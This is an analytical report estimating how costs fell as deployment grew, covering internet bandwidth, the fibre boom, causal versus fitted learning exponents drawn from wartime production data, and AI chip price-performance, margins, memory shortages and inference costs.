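From 2006 to 2010, the transit price fell tenfold, while 50% annual growth would have increased traffic only fivefold. The α for those four years is about 1.4, which implies that total spending on transit roughly halved. Falling margins may explain part of this. DrPeering wrote in 2010 that transit no longer offered any margin and compared it to milk sold below cost to attract customers. Large networks could also avoid paying for transit by exchanging traffic directly, which is called peering. The α of 0.84 for 1998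 to 2010 therefore probably overstates how fast costs fell.

### The fibre boom and crash

Internet traffic doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but by 1997 it was doubling about once a year. Many investors in the late 1990s still believed in the faster rate. Coffman and Odlyzko show that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, every American internet user would have been receiving about 5 Mbps around the clock, which is implausible because most households then used dial-up modems.

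Users did not always fill new capacity at once, contrary to another common belief. JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998 and announced that usage of the new link was brisk, but its traffic records show that use rose by less than a third.

Carriers built for the growth they expected. Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American long-distance fibre mileage grew fivefold and WDM raised the capacity of each fibre about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand across all long-distance networks, including voice, grew only fourfold.

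This makes α very sensitive to the measure of deployment. The real price of transit fell by a factor of 3.3 between 1998 and 2001. If we treat those prices as the start and end of Odlyzko's four-year period, α is 0.19 for potential capacity, 0.37 for cumulative internet traffic, 0.73 for fibre mileage and 0.85 for total demand. Potential capacity is the worst of these measures, because carriers had no traffic to send over most of it.

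The crash then cut prices for reasons unrelated to learning. Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that several local carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and that WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest of its time. Investors lost their money, but much of the fibre from the 1990s is still in use.

One transatlantic cable shows how this lowered prices. The carrier 360networks spent $850 million on it, and a buyer paid $18 million for it in 2003. Running it cost $10 million a year. If we assume the cable lasts 15 years and ignore interest, the original owner had to earn about $67 million a year to break even, while the buyer needed only about $11 million. The buyer could therefore charge a sixth as much for the same capacity without any improvement in technology.

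The effect on α depends on which years the analyst leaves out. These estimates all use American transit prices and cumulative traffic.

| Years used | α |
|---|---|
| 1998–2006 | 0.66 |
| 1998–2000, before most of the bankruptcies | 0.41 |
| 2000–2003, the crash | 0.86 |
| 2003–2006, after the crash | 0.64 |
| 1998–2006, leaving out the changes from 2000 to 2003 | 0.52 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.70 |

Leaving out the crash lowers α from 0.66 to 0.52, and with it the learning rate from 37% to 30%. But leaving out everything before 2002 raises α to 0.70, because it also removes the two years of the boom when prices fell slowly. The price series has no figures for 1996 and 1997, so we can't tell how α behaved over the whole boom.

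Dropping the crash years doesn't completely remove the effect of investors' losses, because carriers that bought cables cheaply could keep charging low prices for years. Suppose the 1998 price covered the full cost of transit but the 2006 price covered only half. The cost would have fallen 15-fold instead of 30-fold, and its α would be 0.52.

Few carriers needed to build new cables for a long time afterwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found that growth in transatlantic cable bandwidth sped up between 1996 and 2001, before about 15 years of stagnation, though AI Impacts has since warned of errors in its analysis. In 2003 the 360networks cable had equipment for only a tenth of its design capacity, so its owner could meet years of growth by adding more equipment.

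### Koh and Magee's longer record

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee compiled a much longer record in a 2006 study of information technology. For data transport, they tracked the speed of the best cables, from telegraph lines to optical fibre, and the speed and distance that a dollar could buy. *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) summarises their finding that performance improved exponentially for more than a century with no sign of a limit, at 19–37% a year across the measures of storage, transport and computation.

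*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the data and rejected a constant rate of progress. Progress sped up in all six series, including both measures of data transport, so an average over the whole century understates the recent rate.

More recent figures for fibre are higher. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reproduces a 2015 estimate by Benson and Magee that optical transmission improved by 65% a year, the fastest of 28 technologies. *Optical Networking Drivers*, from the boom-era textbook *Telecommunications Essentials*, implies even faster progress, with the cost of sending a bit halving every nine months, or falling by 60% a year. In Galbi's list, the cost of transatlantic capacity fell by only about 38% a year between 1995 and 2000.

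Dividing Koh and Magee's rates of progress, 19–37% a year, by the growth rate of monthly American traffic from 1998 to 2006 gives an α of 0.33 to 0.65, which overlaps with the transit estimates. But this compares progress over a century with traffic growth over only eight years, when it was very fast. Coffman and Odlyzko report that transatlantic voice capacity grew by 16% a year over a longer period, from 1927 to 1995. Dividing by this rate gives an α above 1, even at the slow end of Koh and Magee's range.

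An α that high would require spending on transatlantic capacity to fall, so the two series probably don't match. Koh and Magee kept only record-setting performance, which can improve much faster than the average cable in use, and some of their measures don't include cost at all. Their study is evidence of rapid, sustained progress in data transport, but it doesn't provide a learning exponent.

### A range for bandwidth

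Recent prices have fallen more slowly. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the price of a 100 Gbps port in London, New York and Singapore fell by 11–13% a year between 2023 and 2026. If international capacity kept growing by 40% a year, close to its pace from 2020 to 2022, and inflation was 3%, α was between 0.43 and 0.50. *Customers Are Consuming More Bandwidth Than Ever* (TeleGeography, 2025) reports that the price of leased 100 Gbps wavelengths fell by 11% a year between 2021 and 2024, which implies a similar α of about 0.47 after inflation.

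α still depends heavily on local conditions. On the same assumptions, it was 1.4 in Mumbai, where the price fell by 35% a year, but only 0.2 in Seoul, where the price fell by 4%. TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia* attributes Seoul's high prices to government rules on how networks connect to one another. Carriers in both cities can buy similar equipment, so most of the gap must come from competition, regulation and the supply of cables.

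A reasonable range for wholesale bandwidth is an α of 0.4 to 0.8, or a learning rate of 24% to 43%. The lower end is close to the recent figures for major hubs, and the estimate that leaves out the crash is a little higher, at 0.52. The upper end is close to the figure for American transit from 1998 to 2010, which partly reflects falling margins and investors' losses. If deployment grows 100-fold, the price falls to 16% of its starting level with an α of 0.4, and to 2.5% with an α of 0.8.

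## Testing whether deployment caused the cost decline

The fitted exponents, α, for electricity, telephone switching and bandwidth measure how fast cost fell as deployment grew, whatever the cause. The causal exponent, β, measures the effect of deployment alone, so we need β to estimate how much cheaper each technology would have become if people had installed twice as much of it. β can be much smaller than α, even when the data lie exactly on a straight line.

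### How an outside trend inflates the exponent

Some progress doesn't depend on how much of a technology people install. Stronger steel makes better turbines possible, for example, even if its makers developed it for ships. Suppose outside progress of this kind lowers cost at an annual rate τ (which no longer stands for the forecasting horizon), while deployment lowers cost with an exponent of β:

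C = C₀ (X/X₀)^(−β) e^(−τt)

If cumulative deployment grows steadily at rate g, then t = ln(X/X₀)/g, as in Sahal's identity. Substituting this gives

C = C₀ (X/X₀)^(−(β + τ/g))

A regression of cost on deployment therefore gives α = β + τ/g. The τ/g term is omitted-trend bias, which arises because the regression leaves out time and so includes time's effect in the estimated effect of deployment.

For example, let β be 0.2, outside progress 5% a year and deployment growth 25% a year. Then α = 0.2 + 5/25 = 0.4. The learning rate appears to be 24%, but an extra doubling of deployment would lower cost by only 13%. A β of 0.4 with no outside progress would produce the same record, and so would a β of zero with outside progress of 10% a year. The predicted costs in these three cases differ only when deployment growth changes. The table uses logarithmic rates.

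| Growth in cumulative deployment | Actual annual fall in cost (β = 0.2, τ = 5%) | Fall predicted with α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 7% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 15% | 20% |

The fitted exponent is accurate only when deployment grows at the same rate as in the original data. It underestimates the fall in cost when growth is slower and overestimates it when growth is faster.

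If w is the share of the annual decline that comes from outside progress, then β = α(1 − w). In the example w is one half, so β is half of α, but in practice w is difficult to find.

### Lower prices also raise sales

Deployment may lower cost, but lower cost also leads people to buy more. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that learning curves raise major problems when economists use them in energy and climate models. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate Nordhaus's model, which has one equation for cost and another for demand. In terms of annual growth rates, they are

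m = τ + βg

g = εm + d

Here m is the rate at which cost falls. The price elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is the growth in sales for other reasons, such as rising incomes. The model assumes that price equals cost and that cumulative output grows as fast as annual output. Solving the two equations gives

α = m/g = (τ + βd)/(ετ + d)

Suppose sales grow only because the price falls, so d is zero, and let ε be 2 and τ be 5%. If deployment has no effect on cost, so β is zero, cost falls by 5% a year, sales grow by 10% and α is 0.5. If β is 0.2, cost falls by 8.3% a year, sales grow by 16.7% and α is still 0.5. Whenever d is zero and there is some outside progress, α equals 1/ε and cannot be used to estimate β, as in the example of the telephone tariff cut.

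In this model, reverse causation alone causes no bias, because α equals β whenever τ is zero, whatever the elasticity. But real data also contain random shocks, which can create a false learning effect. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2012 simulation by Thompson in which cost depended only on time and persistent shocks. Customers bought more when the price fell, so regressions on the simulated data still showed experience lowering cost.

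Adding a time trend to the regression usually doesn't separate the effect of deployment from that of time, because cumulative output grows too smoothly. Suppose annual cost shocks have a standard deviation of 14.5%, as for solar panels, and the growth rate of cumulative output has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. With 40 yearly changes, the standard error of the learning exponent β is about 0.145/(0.045 × √40), or 0.51. An estimate of 0.2 would then have a 95% interval from roughly −0.8 to 1.2.

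Published estimates have this problem too. Lafond and colleagues report that many of Nordhaus's estimates changed more than tenfold when the regression included a time trend, and many fell far outside the plausible range of 0 to 0.5. They also cite Papineau's 2006 study of renewable energy, in which adding a time trend greatly reduced the learning exponent. These results support Nordhaus's claim that ordinary data can't separate learning from outside progress, but they don't show that learning is absent. Testing for learning requires data in which output changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost.

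### Wartime production as a natural experiment

American military production in the Second World War comes close to meeting this requirement. US defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the military's needs depended mainly on the fighting. In 1940, officials used twelve criteria to award contracts, including price. A shorter list in March 1942 omitted price and put speed of delivery first. A review board wrote in 1943 that the criterion was victory rather than low costs.

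Production also rose and fell abruptly, which makes the effect of experience easier to separate from the effect of time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and was far lower by the following spring. The labour needed for each car continued to fall after the peak, as Wright's law predicts.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The most detailed contains 152 monthly series of labour hours for aircraft, ships and motor vehicles, including 23 previously unpublished series from Ford's archives. The second has early and late unit costs for 523 military products, which they obtained by matching a production handbook with a formerly classified cost handbook. The third contains price indexes for War Department contracts. It leaves out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, whose prices rose.

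For the labour and contract data, they ran regressions on monthly first differences, with a constant to represent outside progress. The 523 products had cost figures for only two dates each, so they compared the change between those dates.

| Data | Exponent without a time trend | β with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 0.25 | 0.22 | 67% |
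| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.19 | 0.11 | 46% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". Annual or monthly output had little effect once the regressions included experience and time, so economies of scale don't appear to explain the result.

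The labour data also provide a check on the bias formula. Cumulative output grew by 20.1% a month on average, and outside progress lowered labour hours by 2.2% a month. The formula gives α = 0.217 + 2.2/20.1 = 0.33, which corresponds to a learning rate of 20%, the rate Wright found for aircraft, while β = 0.217 corresponds to 14%. The table's exponent without a time trend is lower than 0.33 because a regression on first differences gives the most weight to months in which cumulative output grew fastest.

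The estimate that experience accounts for 67% of the decline in labour hours depends on the regression method. A regression on levels, with a time trend, gives a β of 0.30 and outside progress of 0.4% a month, which would attribute more than 90% of the decline to experience. Lafond and colleagues prefer first differences because the errors persist from month to month, but the choice of method affects the result more than the standard errors would imply.

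The evidence from contract prices is weaker. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out their main result. They also had to estimate prewar output for whole categories of products, which adds uncertainty. Under the assumptions they consider plausible, outside progress accounts for at most about 70% of the decline.

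Lafond and colleagues had no data on monthly research spending for individual products, so the experience effect β may combine the effect of practice with that of research that grew alongside production. It may also include the effect of new machinery. They cite Thompson's 2001 study of Liberty ships, which found that greater investment in equipment accounted for most of the rise in output per worker. Many wartime factories also mass-produced fixed designs, whereas most commercial technologies improve through a series of new designs.

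The share of the decline due to experience depends on how fast cumulative output grows, so an analyst can't apply one technology's share to another. If cumulative output in the labour data had grown by 5% a month instead of 20%, with the same β and τ, experience would have accounted for only a third of the decline.

### Separating research from production

A two-factor model replaces the general time trend with a measure of research. In Ouassou and colleagues' review, it has the form

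C = C₀ (X/X₀)^(−β) (R/R₀)^(−γ)

R is research spending, and γ is the exponent for research. If research spending grows at rate r, an analyst who leaves out research spending gets α = β + γr/g. Suppose β is 0.15, γ is 0.2, deployment grows by 20% a year and research spending by 10%. Then α is 0.25, and cost falls by 5% a year. If research spending stopped growing, cost would fall by only 3% a year.

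Ouassou and colleagues point out that α can still give good forecasts if research and production continue to grow together. But their effects are hard to separate when they grow together, and data on companies' research spending is often unavailable, so most analysts use the one-factor model.

Research may also respond to deployment. Atouife and Jenkins cite evidence that solar manufacturers paid for research out of sales revenue. In the example, suppose each 1% increase in deployment leads companies to increase research spending by 0.5%. The total effect of deployment is then 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as α. If a government sets the research budget without regard to sales, the effect is only 0.15. An estimate of a subsidy's effect should include the research it brings about.

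Some cost reductions also come before sales. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee showing considerable progress before products reach the market. Production experience can't explain that progress, although the prospect of future sales may have attracted the investment behind it.

### What this means for the three technologies

An engineering decomposition, such as McNerney and colleagues' breakdown of coal-fired generating cost, shows which cost components changed, but the analyst still has to decide whether deployment changed them.

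For coal-fired electricity from 1902 to 1970, cheaper construction, operation and maintenance account for 23% of the cost decline. If deployment affected only these components, the α of 0.27 to 0.35 becomes a β of roughly 0.06 to 0.08. Including thermal efficiency raises the share to 78% and β to between 0.21 and 0.27. A two-factor model could help narrow this range, but it would need records of what turbine and boiler makers spent on research.

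Most of the remaining decline came from running plants more of the time. More deployment could increase or reduce this saving. A subsidy for appliances that people use at night would make existing plants run more, while a subsidy for building more plants would make each plant run less.

The negative α after 1970 is compatible with a positive β. If β were 0.3, the fivefold growth in cumulative output between 1970 and 2006 would, on its own, have lowered generating cost by 39%. Cost actually rose by 57%, so other changes would have had to raise it about 2.6-fold. If β were 0.1, the required increase would be about 1.9-fold.

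Applying cost shares to α is only approximate, because McNerney and colleagues divide up the decline in cents, while α depends on percentage changes. The difference can be very large. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that China accounts for only 0.05% of the decline in solar costs since 1957, by dividing the fivefold reduction they credit to China by the total reduction of 10,000-fold. But successive reductions multiply, so the calculation should use logarithms, which makes China's share ln 5/ln 10,000, or 17%.

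For telephone switches, progress in digital electronics accounts for between 25% and 90% of the fall in price after 1974. If all that progress came from outside the telephone industry, an α of 0.5 to 1 becomes a β of 0.05 to 0.75. A component model would narrow this range by giving chips their own learning curve, based on worldwide chip production, and applying a curve based on telephone deployment only to the rest of the switch.

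Scale is also hard to separate from technology in telephony. *Productivity, Employment and Technical Change in Canadian Telecommunications* (Denny, Fuss and Everson, 1979) studied Bell Canada, the country's largest telephone company, from 1952 to 1976. Bell Canada's output per unit of all inputs grew by 3.67% a year. The paper attributes at least two-thirds of this growth to larger-scale production and to prices that differed from the cost of supplying one more unit, and the rest to direct long-distance dialling and modern switches.

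In one version of Denny and colleagues' model, a 1% increase in output raised total cost by only 0.81%, so doubling output would lower unit cost by about 12%. This saving is a benefit of deployment, but it depends on the company's current size, so Bell Canada would lose it if customers left. The estimates are also unstable. In their simplest model, technology's share of productivity growth ranges from 50% in 1958–62 to slightly below zero in 1971–76. If they measure output by the number of messages instead of inflation-adjusted revenue, productivity grows by only 1.38% a year. They warn that moderate changes in the data can change technology's share.

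*Estimating the Effects of R&D on Bell System Productivity* models the American telephone system and allows the productivity of each year's new equipment to depend on the research behind it. Research then lowers the cost of service only after telephone companies install the new equipment, so deployment affects the cost even if the companies learn nothing from using it.

Internet bandwidth has no comparable decomposition. A useful one would split the price of transit into the cost of building and running a cable, the data each fibre can carry, the share of capacity in use, and the seller's margin. This would separate the effect of better lasers from the effect of bankruptcies that let new owners buy cables cheaply.

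A two-factor model for bandwidth would require an estimate of how much transmission equipment would have improved without the growth in traffic. Between 1998 and 2006, cumulative American traffic grew by about 64% a year in logarithms, and α was 0.66. If improvements in equipment would have lowered the price by 20% a year regardless of traffic, they contributed 20/64, or 0.31, to α, leaving a β of 0.35.

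The wartime shares give a rough sense of how far β might be below α in each case.

| Technology | Range for α | β if experience explains 40% of the decline | β if it explains 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Telephone switching | 0.5 to 1 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Internet bandwidth | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.53 |

These figures are illustrations, because no one has run a comparable experiment on electricity, telephone switches or bandwidth. The fibre boom suddenly increased deployment, but prices fell partly because carriers had too much capacity. The wartime government renegotiated contracts after the work was finished, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep detailed cost records. No similar records appear to exist for the fibre boom.

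### Forecasts and interventions

A forecast can use the fitted α if deployment and outside progress continue to grow as they did in the data. In the first example, with an α of 0.4 and deployment growing by 25% a year, cost falls by 63% in ten years. That forecast is correct even though deployment causes only half of the decline. Using the β of 0.2 without adding outside progress would predict a fall of only 39%.

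A claim that extra deployment will lower cost must be based on β instead. Suppose a subsidy costs $2 billion a year and doubles cumulative deployment relative to having no subsidy. Without the cost reduction, buyers would spend $10 billion a year on the technology. With an exponent of 0.4, they would appear to save $2.4 billion a year, more than the subsidy costs. With the true β of 0.2, they would save only $1.3 billion a year, less than the subsidy costs.

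*Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) estimates an α of 0.373 from battery costs between 2013 and 2024 and the cumulative number of electric vehicles worldwide, with no time trend in the regression. It then uses α to simulate the Chinese market without subsidies, and concludes that subsidies brought adoption forward by about three years. If half the decline in battery costs came from outside progress, the learning rate would be 12% instead of 23%, and the three-year estimate would be too high. The estimate wouldn't fall by half, though, because subsidies also raised sales directly and encouraged manufacturers to introduce more models.

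The choice of exponent also affects when to invest. Ouassou and colleagues explain that a planning model in which costs fall only with time may recommend waiting a decade for cheaper equipment. If costs fall only with deployment, waiting lowers them only if someone else invests. If both time and deployment lower costs, the planner needs separate estimates of β and τ to weigh waiting against building early.

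The benefits of a subsidy may also go to other countries. Atouife and Jenkins argue that if learning is global, early buyers pay for cost reductions that later buyers elsewhere can benefit from. Early buyers keep more of the advantage when learning is local, but other regions then have to repeat the investment. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that differences between countries in the non-module costs of solar power fade over about seven years, and suggest that countries learn from one another. A country that subsidises solar installation might therefore get cheaper projects at first, but its cost advantage would probably shrink as others caught up.

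## Applying the exponent to AI hardware

AI chips now have price and sales records, so a forecaster can estimate α for them directly and compare it with the ranges for electricity, telephone switching and bandwidth. But the price record covers only three years, and one new generation of chips accounts for most of the improvement.

### An exponent from two growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative capacity has grown at the same rate, Sahal's identity gives α = ln 1.49/ln 2.5 = 0.44, or a learning rate of 26%.

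The same figures imply that real spending on chips grew by a factor of 2.5/1.49, or 1.68, each year. If deployment is measured by cumulative spending, α is ln 1.49/ln 1.68 = 0.77. The historical ranges measure deployment by output, so 0.44 is the comparable figure.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for price-performance growth, 36% to 66% a year, puts α between 0.34 and 0.55. But the two growth rates cover different periods, which is a larger problem that the interval leaves out. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, sales of computing power grew about sixfold. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, so α in 2023 was about 0.03. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

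Older estimates mostly give a lower α. Epoch AI previously found that sales of computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which lowers α to 0.33. It also examined 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use) released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew by 33% a year. Epoch AI also found that computing power from Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019. If these two trends are comparable, α was about 0.34.

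A forecast of both cost and cumulative capacity also implies an exponent. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the cost of owning the equivalent of one H100 falls from $50,000 to $15,000 while cumulative capacity grows from 4 million to 100 million H100-equivalents. These figures give an α of 0.37.

### Rebuilding the cumulative series

A better estimate uses cumulative capacity itself. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI lists real spending on each type of chip and its performance per dollar, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Multiplying the two gives the computing power sold. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent $60.1 billion on chips that averaged 2.32 times the H100's performance per dollar, so they bought the equivalent of 5.4 million H100s.

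The running total must also include the chips sold before 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2022 could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly as many as 860,000 H100s. This estimate leaves out Google's chips, so it is probably too low. For the dollar series, the table assumes that these older chips were as cost-effective as the A100, the H100's predecessor, was in early 2023.

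| Data and method | α, counted in output | α, counted in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard growth rates | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Two endpoints, Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Regression on levels, same quarters | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Regression on first differences, same quarters | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Two endpoints, Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Two endpoints, Q2 2024 to Q4 2025 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The rebuilt series gives a lower α than the dashboard because it includes the surge in sales in 2023. Cumulative capacity grew 23-fold between the first and last quarters. Leaving out the 860,000 H100-equivalents from before 2023 would make that growth appear 165-fold and lower the endpoint estimate of α from 0.30 to 0.18.

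The first-differences estimate of the exponent has a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.53, which corresponds to a learning rate between 7% and 31%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if quarterly shocks were independent, but the gains from Blackwell arrived over several quarters in a row.

The dashboard estimate of 0.44 also mixes two units of computing power. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures capacity by speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the price-performance series multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The two measures usually agree, but they differ for the GB300, the chip buyers spent the most on in late 2025. The GB300 is no faster than the older GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI prices it at $43,000, compared with $37,000 for the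 GB200. Yet the GB300's performance per dollar is a third higher in the price-performance series, almost certainly because of its faster 4-bit arithmetic.

Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers annual price-performance growth from 49% to about 40%, and the dashboard α from 0.44 to 0.37. With that change, sales of computing power in the rebuilt series grow 2.7-fold in 2025 and cumulative capacity almost triples, which matches Epoch AI's estimates. The higher α applies only to buyers whose models run well in 4-bit arithmetic.

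For AI chips up to the end of 2025, a reasonable range for α is 0.3 to 0.45, which corresponds to a learning rate of 19% to 27%.

### Where the gains came from

The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but performs about 200 times as well, according to Epoch AI. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes such gains to higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Shorter number formats also contributed, as did tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

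Denser transistors contributed little to the jump in 2024 and 2025, because the H100 and the B200, the main Blackwell chip, use variants of the same manufacturing process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia instead joined two large pieces of silicon in one package and gave the B200 2.4 times as much memory as the H100. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the B200's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor, costs $2,900, that packaging costs $1,100, and that the silicon that does the calculations accounts for less than 15% of the total.

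These sources of progress depend on AI deployment to different degrees. Makers of phones and ordinary computers paid for much of the progress in manufacturing, but AI's influence is growing. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) finds that Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 3% of total US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of TSMC's most advanced capacity as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to a newer process.

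Packaging already depends mostly on AI. In its cost model, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia alone uses 63–70% of TSMC's capacity for the type of packaging that joins processors to HBM. If AI deployment doubled, TSMC's cumulative experience with this packaging would nearly double. Its experience with transistors would grow much less, as with the chips in telephone switches.

The trend from before the AI boom gives a rough estimate of the causal exponent, β. If GPU price-performance would have kept growing by 33% a year without any AI deployment, that outside progress accounts for ln 1.33/ln 2.5, or 0.31, of the α of 0.44, which leaves a β of 0.13. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used most, the earlier trend was 40% a year, which leaves a β of 0.07.

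Both values of β could be too low. The earlier data measure speed in 32-bit arithmetic, so they aren't fully comparable with the recent series. Outside progress might also have slowed without AI customers to pay for it. But the two values suggest that if AI developers had bought twice as many chips, the price of computing might have been only 5–9% lower, rather than the 26% that α implies.

### Margins and the memory shortage

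The estimates of α use prices, and Nvidia's chip prices are far above its production costs. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the gross margin on the H100 above 85%, while the B200's production cost implies a margin of about 80%. If both figures are right, production cost rose from 15% of the price to 20%. That change would lower the price of computing by 25% even if the cost of producing it stayed the same.

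Spending on components gives a second check. The four largest American chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the computing power sold roughly tripled in the rebuilt series. The component cost of a unit of computing therefore fell by about a quarter, while its price fell by almost half. For that year, α is roughly 0.25 for component cost and 0.56 for price. The comparison is approximate because the sales data also include Chinese chips, and component costs exclude research and software.

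A shift in spending between suppliers can also look like learning. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which includes a much smaller margin. At late-2025 prices, moving 10% of spending from the GB300 to Google's TPU v6e would raise average price-performance by 15% even if neither chip improved. This matters more now that Google's chips are spreading quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

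The price-performance series ends in 2025, so it misses the memory shortage that followed. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. More AI deployment made this memory more expensive because manufacturers had moved most of their production to HBM and server products and expected little new factory capacity before 2027.

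Epoch AI found that HBM accounted for 63% of AI chip component costs by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Components made up about 27% of what buyers paid in 2025. If HBM doubled in price and suppliers passed on only the extra cost, chips would cost 17% more, cancelling about five months of progress at the recent rate. If suppliers kept the same percentage margin, chips would cost 63% more, cancelling about 15 months.

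Matsuoka assumes that computation per dollar will grow by 25% a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and by 10% a year if the shortage lasts until 2030. If cumulative capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, α would be 0.24 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, which is well below the range for electricity.

### Rental prices and power

Rental prices depend even more on scarcity. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic leases a data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips from xAI for about $1.25 billion a month, or up to $8.60 per chip-hour. Matsuoka's cost model spreads the price of a chip over four years, adds 50% for the rest of the system, and includes electricity and operations. By this estimate, owning a $26,000 H100 costs about $1.44 an hour and owning a $37,000 B200 costs about $1.94. The lease may cover services that the model leaves out, but an exponent based on rents like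 this would mostly measure how badly customers needed chips.

Electricity accounts for only about 5% of the H100's hourly cost in this calculation. At the rate of improvement reported in Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, the electricity cost of each operation falls with an α of 0.37, close to the estimates for chips. This assumes that electricity prices stay constant and capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

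Power affects prices more when a data centre can't get enough of it. Matsuoka estimates that Rubin chips deliver about 2.2 times as much data from memory per watt as the H100. An owner with a fixed power supply can gain enough from this that Nvidia could charge more for the newer chip without losing the sale. The purchase price would then include part of the value of scarce power.

### Why FLOP per dollar misstates the cost of inference

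Most hardware statistics count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic. But the speed of inference, which means running a trained model for users, often depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. Schreiber, of the AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that inference has two stages. The chip first processes the user's prompt, and arithmetic speed largely determines how long this takes. It then generates the reply one token, or piece of a word, at a time. It has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit at this stage.

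Suppose generating each token requires reading 40 gigabytes of parameters from memory. An H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to read those parameters 84 times. The chip can therefore generate at most 84 tokens a second for a single user, and faster arithmetic would not raise that limit.

The table compares three Nvidia chips, using performance and prices from Epoch AI and memory bandwidth from Matsuoka, with the H100 set to 1.

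| Chip | Price | Arithmetic per dollar | Memory bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $26,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | $37,000 | 1.76 | 1.68 |
| GB300 | $43,000 | 2.33 | 1.44 |

Per dollar, the GB300 provides 133% more arithmetic than the H100 but only 44% more memory bandwidth. It has almost no bandwidth advantage per dollar over the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, if the H200 also costs $26,000. Matsuoka therefore measures the cost of generating tokens in dollars per petabyte of data read from memory.

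Memory bandwidth is also an incomplete measure, because large models run on many chips at once and depend on the links between them. Blackwell systems can connect 72 chips in a single rack. Epoch AI built an index that includes both memory and these links, and found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If real spending grew 1.68-fold, as the dashboard figures imply, agent capacity per dollar grew 2.7-fold and α was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for arithmetic. FLOP per dollar can therefore overstate progress for one chip generating text and understate it for a large system running agents.

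The cost of a token also depends on how an operator uses the hardware. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how busy the chips were. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models another cause of variation, the trade-off between cost and speed. When a chip serves many users together, it reads the parameters once for all of them, which lowers the cost of each token but makes each user wait longer.

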